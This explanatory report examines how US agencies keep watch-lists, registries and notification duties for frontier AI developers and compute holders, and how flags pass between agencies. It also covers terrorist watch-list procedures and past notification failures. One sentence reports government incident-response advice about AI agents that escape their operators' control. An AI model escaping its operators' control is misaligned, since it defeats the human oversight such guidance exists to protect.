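# Watch-lists and registries for AI developers and compute holders: how agencies share flags and who must notify whom

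## What are watch-lists, registries and duties to notify, and why does no agency see the whole picture?

A watch-list is a list of people or organisations that officials have orders to check for and treat differently. A registry is a record of everyone who does or holds a certain thing, whether or not anyone suspects them. A duty to notify is a legal obligation to tell a specific body about a specific kind of event within a set time. Governments have long used all three to keep track of travellers, guns and dangerous materials. In the 2020s they began to apply them to artificial intelligence, particularly to the companies that build the most capable systems and those that own the chips these systems run on. In the United States no single office is in charge of this information. The agency that licenses chip exports, intelligence and police agencies, and a few states hold parts of it, and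 private companies hold much of it.

Watch-lists, registries and approved lists differ in what happens to a person whose name is missing. An airline's no-fly list is a watch-list. The clerk checks it for a traveller's name, a match changes what happens next, and a traveller who isn't on it can board. A vehicle register is a registry. Every car owner must be in it, so being listed carries no stigma, and someone who is missing either owns no car or is breaking the law. A school's list of the adults who may collect a child is an approved list, and an adult who isn't on it can't collect the child.

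All of these have counterparts in AI, or soon will. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on chips, keeps an Entity List of organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. New York is about to start a registry of large AI developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce has approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them.

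The information agencies share usually takes the form of a flag, a recorded warning that one body makes about a person or organisation for others to see. Some flags rest on a revocation, the withdrawal of a licence, visa, registration or other permission. Others rest only on a lead, which is unproven information that may point to a crime or attack and needs investigation. If a flag does not show which it rests on, readers have to guess whether it reflects a recorded decision or a suspicion that may turn out to be unfounded. An agency gives onward notice when it passes a report it has received to other agencies that need it.

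### Compute, weights and the 10^26 threshold

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, in practice specialised chips in data centres. A compute holder is a company or person that owns, hosts or rents out large amounts of it. Compute appeals to regulators because they can find it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual argument: training needs physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and the number of operations is a measurable stand-in for a model's ability.

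Model weights, the numbers learned in training, are harder to track. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes them as the files that contain what the AI learned. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, and a thief can send a copy over a network without it going through customs.

The laws of California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq's *California Governor Signs Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, this threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, and the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change to the model. By a rough calculation, 25,000 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip of the mid-2020s, would need nearly four months to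 reach 10^26 operations. This assumes that each chip runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed of about 10^15 operations a second.

It is hard to hide 25,000 chips, but nobody outside the company counts the operations they perform. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. The threshold is also fixed, while the compute used to train leading systems has, by Ansari's account, doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer at a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about twenty months. California's technology department must therefore review the definitions every year from 2027.

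Both states reserve their heavier obligations for "large" frontier developers. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the test, which is whether the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A young laboratory with billions from investors and few sales is therefore a frontier developer but not a large one. A company that owns 100,000 chips and rents all of them to others is not a frontier developer of any size.

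### The seven steps from observation to correction

A warning helps only if several people in different places each do their part in turn. Suppose a cloud provider rents 2,000 chips to a start-up called Northlake Analytics.

1. Someone observes. An engineer at the provider sees that the customer logs in from a country to which the provider may not rent such chips.
2. Someone records. The engineer writes down the name, the dates, the account details and the reason for concern, in a form that a colleague can search a year later.
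3. Someone matches the identity. The provider's compliance staff establish which of several companies called Northlake actually pays the bill, and who owns it.
4. Someone notifies. The provider tells a body with the power to do something, here BIS.
5. The recipient acknowledges. BIS confirms that the report has arrived and says who now has the case.
6. Someone acts. BIS opens an investigation, refuses a licence, or gives onward notice to the FBI.
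7. Someone corrects or removes the entry. If the log-ins came from an employee on holiday, the provider and BIS withdraw the flag, and so does everyone who received a copy.

If each step worked nine times in ten, and a failure at one did not affect the others, the first six steps would all succeed in only about 53 cases out of 100. Passing the notice on to the FBI adds more steps, because the FBI has to match Northlake's identity against its own files and acknowledge the report.

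A duty to notify governs only the fourth step, so the quality of the first three depends on the company. In New York, where the duty begins in January 2027, a developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so, as Infobae reports. If a company's engineers notice something odd in March but don't work out what it was until May, a report in May may still be on time.

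### Who holds what in the United States

The federal body that works most directly with AI models is a small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

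Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave a role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. In October, the NSA, the standards institute NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued advice on AI agents that escape their operators' control. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the advice's ten practices, which include notifying the government, are also voluntary.

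| Holder | What it knows | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Export licence applications, approved buyers and quantities, findings of its end-use checks (visits to see whether goods are where the buyer said) | Sales inside the US, which need no export licence; most of what happens to a chip after delivery |
| CAISSI | Results of its tests on models that developers submit | Models that nobody submits; who owns the chips |
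| NSA | Foreign intelligence; classified scores of models' cyber capabilities | Unreleased models whose developers stay out of the voluntary scheme |
| CISA | Software flaws, and intrusions into civilian agencies and companies that report them | Incidents that a developer keeps to itself |
| FBI | Criminal, counter-intelligence and terrorism cases, and the leads behind them | Chip orders and training runs that nobody has reported as suspicious |
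| Pentagon | Its own suppliers; companies it has listed as Chinese military companies or as supply-chain risks | Dealings between private firms that have no defence contract |
| Treasury | Sanctioned parties; banks' reports of suspicious payments | What the buyer does with the chips or server time that a payment bought |
| States | In California, incident reports and quarterly risk summaries from developers; similar reports in New York and Illinois later | Federal licence files, classified test results, most compute holders |
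| Chip makers | Direct customers, orders, serial numbers | Resale by distributors; the work the chips do |
| Cloud providers | Customers' names and bills, chip-hours, network layout, power draw | Chips on a customer's own premises; the same customer's accounts elsewhere |
| Developers | Their own training runs, security breaches and suspended users | Users whom rivals have suspended; government suspicions; stolen copies of their weights |

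Putting all the records into one database would not by itself give an agency the whole picture, because a BIS licence names an importer, a cloud provider's bill names an account holder, and a state filing names a developer. The same organisation can appear in all three under different names, with no common number linking the entries. Someone would first have to match the identities, which is the third step of the chain.

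Agencies' largest blind spot is what happens to a chip after it is sold. Export controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses the chip, notice when it moves on through a third country, and stop a restricted company from renting the same computing power online. Ansari judges that the controls provide none of these abilities. Cloud providers could fill part of the gap, since they already collect the relevant data for billing. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, though no one has systematically tested it on customers who disguise what they do. But each provider sees only its own machines, and a customer turned away by one can split the job among several others. To catch this, a government would need reports from all of them, and no federal rule now in force requires them to report large training runs.

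Secrecy also makes it harder for agencies to see the whole picture. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By mid-October outsiders still could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. One reason to keep the NSA's test classified is that an adversary who knew it could work out which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. An official in Sacramento who receives an incident report has no public way to learn whether the NSA has already found a fault in the same model.

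Even the parts of the executive branch do not work together well. In October the White House planned to bring three of CAISSI's senior officials under its own direction, and a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

### What is in force in December 2026

No US registry of AI developers is in force in early December 2026. New York's will be the first, when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers that build, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York must file by the day the law takes effect. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires each of them to give every name it does business under, its offices, its main owners and three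 contact people, and the state will publish the list of those that have filed. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day, a very small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue, though the state can also impose other penalties. The statute does not list chips or data centres among the required items, although the office that runs the registry may ask for more information.

California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish documents and report incidents. It does not require them to register, so the state learns of a developer when the developer publishes or reports something.

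There is no registry for compute either. The closest equivalent was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from cloud companies with very large clusters, capable of more than 10^20 operations a second (roughly 100,000 H100s) over fast internal networks. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Bills in Congress would create a federal model registry and make large data centres disclose their power and water use, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still treated federal rules for frontier AI as proposals in mid-November. The accord that six companies are now carrying out with the White House is voluntary. CNA's *US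 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists its steps as board reviews, internal controls and outside auditors, and does not mention a register.

There is no public sign of a single watch-list for AI. Agencies flag AI developers and compute holders on lists they built for wider purposes, such as the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and the Treasury's sanctions list. An intelligence agency may well keep a classified list, but a chip distributor or cloud provider could not check a new customer against it.

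## How do terrorism-related flags pass between agencies, and what does the law let them share?

The terrorist watch-list is the US government's most developed system for turning one agency's suspicion into a flag that others can act on. In early 2003, nine federal agencies kept a dozen separate lists. That year President George W. Bush ordered the FBI to merge them and to staff the new centre around the clock, so that police and intelligence officers could call to check a name, according to Reason's *Minority Report* (2026). The merged list, officially the Terrorist Screening Dataset, includes people but not organisations. If an agency suspected that the start-up Northlake Analytics was renting chips for a terrorist group, it could nominate the company's directors for the list, but it would have to flag the company itself in another system.

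### From nomination to screening list

A listing begins when an agency nominates someone. Nominations draw on information from police, intelligence and homeland security agencies, US embassies, and foreign governments that have agreed to exchange it, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

If the link is to international terrorism, the nomination goes to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. NCTC keeps a classified database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), which holds the person's identity and the evidence against them. If the link is purely domestic, only the FBI may investigate and nominate, and the name comes from the FBI's own case system. Both kinds of nomination go to the Threat Screening Center, a multi-agency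 office that the FBI runs, whose staff accept or reject them.

The usual standard is reasonable suspicion. The nominator must point to specific information that, together with everything else known about the person, gives reason to suspect that he or she has engaged in terrorism, is doing so, or intends to. Preparing or aiding an attack also counts. A hunch isn't enough, but the standard is lower than the probable cause police need for an arrest. No judge reviews the decision.

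A nomination also needs enough identifying detail for a screener to tell the suspect from a stranger with the same name. The amount required varies by part of the list, and the government keeps the exact minimum secret. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes the parts as follows.

| Part of the list | Who is on it | What a listed US citizen or permanent resident may experience |
|---|---|---|
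| No Fly List | People who meet the standard and also threaten aircraft, the homeland or US government sites abroad, or who threaten a violent act of terrorism and could carry it out | No boarding of any flight to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee and Expanded Selectee Lists | People who meet the standard; the Selectee List has further, secret criteria | Extra screening at the airport, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
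| Other known or suspected terrorists | Everyone else who meets the standard | For permanent residents, refusal of citizenship or of entry |
| Exceptions | Associates of suspects, who do not meet the standard themselves | Loss of fast-track airport screening; for permanent residents, closer immigration checks |

The Threat Screening Center sends different parts of its watchlist to different agencies. Airport screeners receive the two selectee lists. The large default group goes to every agency that screens people, and the exceptions go mainly to the Departments of Homeland Security and State, for visas and immigration. Border, visa, police and military systems receive exports, and so do some private entities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024).

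These exports contain names, birth dates, photographs and fingerprints, but the evidence stays in the classified database. This separation is why the system can work at its current scale. The list is sensitive but unclassified, so a deputy with no security clearance can receive a flag based on an intercepted phone call. However, the deputy can't tell whether the case behind the flag is strong or weak.

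### Encounters and removals

Suppose a sheriff's deputy in Texas stops a driver for speeding. The deputy or a dispatcher runs the name through the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police also use to look for fugitives and stolen cars. If the name resembles one on the watch-list, an alert appears with instructions to call the Threat Screening Center and not to tell the driver about a possible listing. An analyst at the center asks for details, such as a description of the vehicle, and tries to determine whether the driver is the listed person. A match alone is not grounds for arrest, and the deputy has only the ordinary powers of a traffic stop.

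The phone call settles the person's identity and tells the FBI where a suspect was that day and in what car. But police don't always call. In 12 of GAO's 26 interviews with police bodies in California, Michigan, Texas and Virginia, officials said officers did not consistently report encounters when they should. GAO picked those states partly because they report many encounters, and it does not treat the interviews as a national sample. It also found that the FBI had no plan for explaining its watch-list policies to local police and did not check whether states taught those policies. The FBI accepted GAO's recommendations on all three points.

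Names come off the list by much the same process that put them on, and the Threat Screening Center again makes the decision. GAO's 2025 report gives three reasons why a listing may no longer be justified: the evidence turns out to be wrong, an innocent traveller's details have got into a suspect's record, or the person's circumstances have changed, for example because they have ended the association with a suspect that led to their listing. When an FBI investigation finds no link to terrorism, the bureau must close it and request the person's removal from the list. Travellers can also ask the Department of Homeland Security for a review, though officials will seldom tell them whether they are listed.

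### Cartels, domestic threats and the size of the list

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, gave the latest official figure for the size of the list in January 2025, about 1.1 million people. Reason reports that fewer than 10,000 of them were Americans when President Trump's second term began. CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* reported a much higher total in 2023, based on court records, government documents and interviews. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two totals, but CBS may have counted identities, and one person can have several.

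The list has grown since. On his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14157, which began the process of designating drug cartels and gangs as terrorist organisations. A month later the State Department designated eight, including the Sinaloa cartel, MS-13 and Tren de Aragua. A former FBI assistant director sent out a document saying agencies were "required to share" with NCTC what they knew about the groups' members, including family members and associates, according to The Financial Express' *FBI looks to add drug cartel suspects to terror watch list*. In the first month of the effort, NCTC added over 21,000 cartel and gang entries, ODNI's *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* (2025) reports.

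By the end of 2025 the number had passed 85,000. A senior official quoted in Fox News' *US blocks 10K narcoterrorists as terror watchlist swells by 85K in 2025* describes these as people put on the watch-list, but elsewhere the article describes them as additions to the database that feeds it. The Threat Screening Center still has to accept each name from that database before it goes on the list. If it accepted them all, the list grew by about 8 per cent. El Diario de Sonora's *Orden ejecutiva de Trump convierte a cárteles mexicanos y pandillas latinoamericanas* (2026) reports that anyone with a documented link to the groups went on the list automatically. That conflicts with the FBI document, under which the centre would lead the choice of names.

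Border encounters with listed people rose sharply after the change. El Diario de Sonora reports 52 in the fiscal year 2024, 3,704 in 2025 and 4,801 in the first five months of 2026. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, projects 12,292 along the land borders for all of 2026, about sixteen times an earlier level. That implies an earlier level of nearly 770 a year, so the figure of 52 probably covers only some crossings. On either count, the rise comes largely from a decision about whom to call a terrorist, and it is poor evidence that more people are trying to cross to carry out attacks. The FBI also warned local police to expect more terrorism alerts at traffic stops, which means more calls for officers to make, and they already skip some of them.

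The screening system can also cover people suspected of things other than terrorism. A 2017 presidential memorandum, NSPM-7, told agencies to share identity information about five other groups: cyber attackers, foreign intelligence agents, foreign military threats, transnational criminals and weapons proliferators. Someone who smuggles chips to a foreign army could plausibly count as a weapons proliferator. In September 2025 Trump signed a different memorandum with the same number. It covers domestic terrorism and lists "anti-Americanism" and hostility to traditional views on family and religion among the motives to look for. Klippenstein's *FBI’s New Political Pre-Crime Center*, a hostile account of the administration's budget request, reports that the FBI now runs a joint centre under this memorandum with staff from ten agencies.

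In March 2026 the FBI asked suppliers about artificial intelligence for the Threat Screening Center. In the passage that Reason quotes, the FBI asks for models that predict where the government's systems might hold more information relevant to existing records. Such a tool could add people to the list, since the new information may concern other people. Reason interprets the request more broadly, as one for software that predicts who might become a terrorist.

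### Pathogens, guns and chemicals

No federal agency routinely vets the people who control large amounts of compute. The closest comparisons are people who handle dangerous pathogens, buy guns or work at high-risk chemical plants. The government checks all three groups against terrorism information, but its response to a match differs greatly between them.

The rules for pathogens are the strictest. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax, Ebola virus or another germ or toxin on the federal list of "select agents" must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. Everyone who will have access must also pass a security risk assessment. The applicant sends the FBI a form and fingerprints, and a dedicated unit searches criminal, immigration and national security databases. Some findings, such as a conviction for a serious crime, lead to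 automatic refusal. The licensing agency may also refuse an applicant with no convictions if any federal police or intelligence agency reasonably suspects them of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of being an agent of a foreign power. The FBI searches the databases, and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture decides. A licensing office for compute could work with the intelligence agencies in roughly the same way.

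Being on the watch-list is not a legal ground for refusing a gun sale. When someone tries to buy a gun from a licensed dealer, the FBI's background check system searches the watch-list along with criminal and other records. A match delays the sale while FBI staff confirm the buyer's identity and ask the agents who know the case whether anything, such as a conviction or an indictment, disqualifies the buyer. If they find nothing within three business days, the dealer may go ahead. GAO counted 2,233 checks on listed people for guns or explosives between February 2004 and December 2014, and 2,043, about 91 per cent, ended with permission to proceed. Investigators still learn that their suspect has tried to buy a weapon, which is a useful lead.

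Members of Congress have tried several times to let the Attorney General refuse such sales, most prominently after a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in June 2016. They argued that it makes no sense to stop a person from boarding an aircraft and then sell him a rifle. Gun-rights groups and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the idea. The ACLU objected that officials would take away a right because of a secret suspicion that the buyer had no fair chance to contest. The Orlando case gives the proposal limited support, because the FBI had listed the gunman during an investigation in 2013 but removed him when it closed the case in 2014, two years before he bought his guns.

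High-risk chemical plants helped vet their own workers under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007. Any plant that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it to the government. Officials, most recently at CISA, then judged about 3,200 plants to be high-risk. These plants had to check the identity, criminal record and right to work of anyone with access to sensitive areas. They couldn't check for terrorist ties, because private employers can't search the watch-list, so they sent the names to CISA or accepted a credential that showed another agency had already vetted the worker. If a name matched, CISA did not routinely tell the plant. Federal investigators decided whether to contact it.

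The law behind all of this lapsed on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 that month to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected in the Senate. CISA could no longer require plants to report their chemicals, inspect them, enforce their security plans or vet their workers. The agency estimated that about 300 names a day were going unvetted. At that rate, the total would have reached about 365,000 by early December 2026 if nothing had replaced the programme. Two years after the lapse, Congress had still not restored the programme, and CISA was offering plants advice and voluntary assessments instead. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) lists three authorities that Congress extended in its September 2026 stopgap, and the chemical programme is not among them.

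The lapse also made the government's register of plants unreliable. CISA still had its old records, but a company that acquired a dangerous stock of chemicals in 2024 had no duty to report it. A compute registry with an expiry date would run the same risk, and its records would go out of date faster, because data centres grow and change hands more quickly than chemical plants.

### One-time and continuous vetting

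A gun check applies to a single sale. If the sale goes through, the FBI must destroy the buyer's identifying details within 24 hours, because Congress did not want the checks to create a federal register of gun owners. If NCTC nominates the buyer to the watch-list a week later, the FBI's check records won't show that he recently bought a rifle.

Approval to work with select agents lasts for up to three years. If new suspicions are equally likely to arise at any time during a three-year approval, and nobody checks before it expires, the average wait until the next check is eighteen months. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins must therefore keep assessing their own staff, and must give colleagues a way to report worrying behaviour. CISA's chemical programme went further and repeatedly compared the names it held with the watch-list as the list changed, so a worker who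 passed in January could produce a match in March without anyone at the plant doing anything.

Continuous vetting catches people whose connections change, but it only works if the government keeps the names of everyone it has cleared. The result is a registry of mostly innocent people, and each new comparison could produce a false match. Checks on compute customers also face this trade-off. A cloud provider that checks a customer only when the account opens will not notice if a sanctioned company buys the customer a year later. To catch the sale, somebody would have to keep a list of large customers and their owners and regularly compare it with the government's flags.

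Either kind of vetting depends on names being added to the list promptly. If an FBI field office has a lead but has not yet nominated anyone, even the most frequent checks against the list will find no match.

### What the law lets agencies share

Suppose four parts of the government each have information about Northlake Analytics. The NSA has intercepted a message to its founder. BIS has a licence application. A federal grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, has the company's bank records. The State Department has the founder's visa file. Different rules govern how each kind of information can be shared, and some are less restrictive than their reputation suggests.

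The NSA's message is classified. Under the executive order on classification, an agency that receives such a document may usually pass it to another agency whose staff have clearance and need it for their work. The exception is originator control, a marking that lets the agency that produced the information decide who else sees it. If the NSA uses this marking, an FBI analyst who thinks BIS should see the message has to ask the NSA first. The NSA may have good reason to refuse, since a licence denial that only the intercept could explain would warn Northlake that someone is listening. Agencies commonly get around this by writing a short version that leaves out the source and has a lower classification or none. The watch-list does the same on a large scale by separating the name from the evidence.

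Immigration law has its own confidentiality rule for visa files, which allows their use in enforcing US laws. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids agencies to disclose a person's record without consent unless one of twelve exceptions applies, but it protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover companies or most visa applicants.

The exceptions are still broad if Northlake's founder is a citizen. One covers any "routine use" that the agency has announced in advance and that is compatible with its reason for collecting the record. Another lets an agency answer a written request from the head of a law enforcement agency. Stricter rules from 1988 govern computer matching, the automated comparison of whole sets of records. Agencies need a written agreement and the approval of an internal board, and they must independently verify a match and notify the person before acting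 on it. But these rules mainly cover benefits and federal payrolls, and they exempt foreign counter-intelligence checks and matches made in an investigation already open on a particular person. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, but an executive order can't override an Act of Congress.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps the licence applications in BIS's files from the public unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. But within the federal government, it requires officials who obtain information relevant to enforcing export controls to give it to the agencies responsible for enforcement, as far as the protection of sources and investigations allows. The Act sets no deadline for this and does not direct anyone to inform a state.

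The file may also contain business secrets, such as how many chips Northlake wants and what it will do with them. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose such information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. Government lawyers generally accept that one agency can give another the information it needs for official work. But the penalty falls on the individual official, who has good reason to ask a lawyer before sending anything because there is no comparable penalty for withholding it.

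The bank records are the hardest to share, because grand jury secrecy binds the jurors, the prosecutors and any official to whom the prosecutors show the material. A BIS agent helping with the criminal case may see the records but may use them only for that case. The BIS official who decides on Northlake's licence normally may not see them. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that even the Justice Department's own civil lawyers need a court order, based on a particular need, to see grand jury material. Since 2001 prosecutors have been able to share grand jury material that involves foreign intelligence with national security officials, and to warn state or foreign governments of a threatened attack. How widely prosecutors can share Northlake's bank records may therefore depend on whether the records point to a foreign government or only to fraud.

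Under these rules, the government could still tell BIS, in some form, to scrutinize Northlake. But someone must first decide that each transfer is lawful and worth the effort, and the rules set no deadline for that decision. Sharing with a cloud provider or a state is even harder because most of their staff lack clearances.

### CIRCIA and the 24-hour rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) sets deadlines for sharing cyber incident reports rather than leaving the timing to agencies. A company must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA then has 24 hours to make the report available to the other federal agencies that need it. Any other federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must give it to CISA within 24 hours.

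Under these deadlines, if the company reports straight to CISA, other agencies should have the report within 96 hours of when the company formed its belief. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) says the company may instead report first to another agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. That route can take up to five days (72 hours plus 24 plus 24). The law sets no deadline for the receiving agencies to act on the report.

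In return, regulators may not take enforcement action against a company using information they obtained solely through its CIRCIA report. The report is also exempt from freedom of information requests, and no one can sue the company for filing it. These protections make it safer for a company to report early, before its lawyers know who was at fault. But a regulator who learns of a serious lapse only from a report must find evidence of it elsewhere before taking enforcement action.

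CIRCIA would probably cover the big AI developers and cloud providers. Information technology is one of its sixteen sectors, and the proposed rule covers companies in those sectors that are too large to count as small businesses. A theft of model weights over a network looks like the kind of substantial loss of confidentiality that companies must report. The engineer who sees Northlake log in from a forbidden country has no such duty, because nobody has broken into anything, and a customer's use of chips it paid for is not a cyber incident even if the purpose is prohibited.

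The duties do not yet bind companies or agencies because CISA has not issued its final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024 but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). Much of the trouble came from the draft's breadth. It would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to an estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), and require them to keep records of each incident for two years. Industry asked for clearer definitions and less overlap with other reporting rules.

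CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027. Meanwhile, CISA has improved its voluntary form. Companies are now asked to describe an attacker's methods in standard terms, so that analysts can see when two companies are describing the same campaign.

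Voluntary reports depend on an older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with one another, and it sets privacy rules for what they send. The Act covers only technical signs such as malicious code, attack methods and software flaws, so a cloud provider that warned a rival about Northlake's odd log-ins probably could not rely on it. It matters more for attacks on AI companies. According to Federal News Network, industry groups argue that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws, could not work without the Act.

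The 2015 law was due to expire after ten years, and Congress has since kept it in force through short extensions. It lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. The current extension runs to 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill whose section 1706 would extend the law through 2035 and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, the obstacle is again Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants any long renewal to include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

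On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a combined bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). The main dispute was over limits on the war with Iran, and one Republican negotiator thought the two parties were 90 per cent of the way to a deal on funding (Jewish Insider, 2026, *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems*). If Congress passes no extension by 11 December, the protections will lapse for the third time in fifteen months.

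## Where has notification between agencies failed before, and why?

Agencies often fail to pass on warnings that the law allows or even requires them to share. Auditors and investigators have reconstructed three such failures in detail. They involved visas that the State Department revoked on terrorism grounds after 11 September 2001, a conviction that the US Air Force never reported to the FBI, and tens of thousands of out-of-state driving notices that staff in Massachusetts left in mail bins. In each case, the failure came after an official had made and recorded a decision.

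### Visas revoked on terrorism grounds

After the September 2001 attacks, the State Department received a large amount of information about suspected terrorists, some of whom seemed to hold US visas already. Often the department couldn't tell whether the visa holder was the suspect or someone with a similar name. In those cases it revoked the visa as a precaution, so that anyone who still wanted to travel had to apply again and answer more questions. By the end of 2002 it had revoked the visas of 240 people this way. GAO's *Border Security* (2003) traces the paperwork for each of them.

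After each visa revocation, State's visa office was supposed to fax the certificate to the Lookout Unit of the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), which put names on the list that border inspectors checked. It was also supposed to enter the name in State's own list, which consular officers check before they issue a visa, and to cable the embassy or consulate that had issued the visa, with copies to the main communications centres of the INS and the FBI. None of the agencies had written procedures for this. State and the Justice Department had settled the routine informally years earlier, when such revocations were rare.

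The Lookout Unit had 150 faxes on file, which had taken a day or two to arrive on average. In another 47 cases the unit got only the cable, which took 12 days on average and 29 at most. In the remaining 43 cases, 18 per cent of the total, the unit said it had received nothing. State couldn't prove that it had sent those faxes, because it had no transmission receipts. It had no central log of revocations either, and its staff had to search old cables to give GAO a list.

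The cable was slow to reach the INS's Lookout Unit because State marked the copies "information only", so the INS communications centre sent them to a different division first. An official there told GAO that a cable marked "action" or "urgent" would have gone straight to the unit. The marking mattered even more at the FBI, which got no fax. The bureau's communications centre received the cables, but FBI officials couldn't show that any had reached the Counterterrorism Division. The cables also said only that a visa had been revoked, not that the revocation had to do with terrorism. State's visa office thought the INS passed relevant information on to the FBI.

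State also failed to warn its own staff. In 64 of the 240 cases, it did not enter the revocation in its own list within two weeks. A consular officer in another country might then have issued a new visa without asking for a security check, although many of the 64 people had other warnings against their names. State and the INS had already agreed on a code that would automatically copy State's entry to the border inspectors' list. State made the code compulsory in August 2002 but did not use it for any of the 27 visas it revoked in the rest of the year.

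The Lookout Unit generally posted a name within a day of receiving a notice. But in 21 cases it entered the wrong nationality, usually because the person was born in one country and a citizen of another. An inspector comparing the entry with a passport could have missed the match.

At least four people entered the country after State had revoked their visas, and the failure was different each time. The Lookout Unit never received a notice about one of them, and the cable about another arrived two days after the person entered. The unit listed a third under the wrong nationality. It listed the fourth correctly, but an inspector still let that person in a month later, which the INS couldn't explain. Inspectors did turn away at least 14 of the 240, because of the revocation or some other warning on the list.

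GAO counted 30 people with revoked visas who might still be in the country. Of these, 29 had arrived before the revocation, and the other was one of four who had entered afterwards. The Lookout Unit did not routinely check whether the people it listed were already in the country, and it seldom notified the INS investigators who could have looked for them. The investigators generally didn't look, because they believed that a revoked visa did not make it illegal to stay. Under the standard certificate, a revocation took effect at once unless the holder was in the United States, in which case it took effect on departure. The INS could try to deport someone on the evidence behind the revocation, but State sent the INS very little of that evidence, and the agency that had supplied it sometimes refused to release it.

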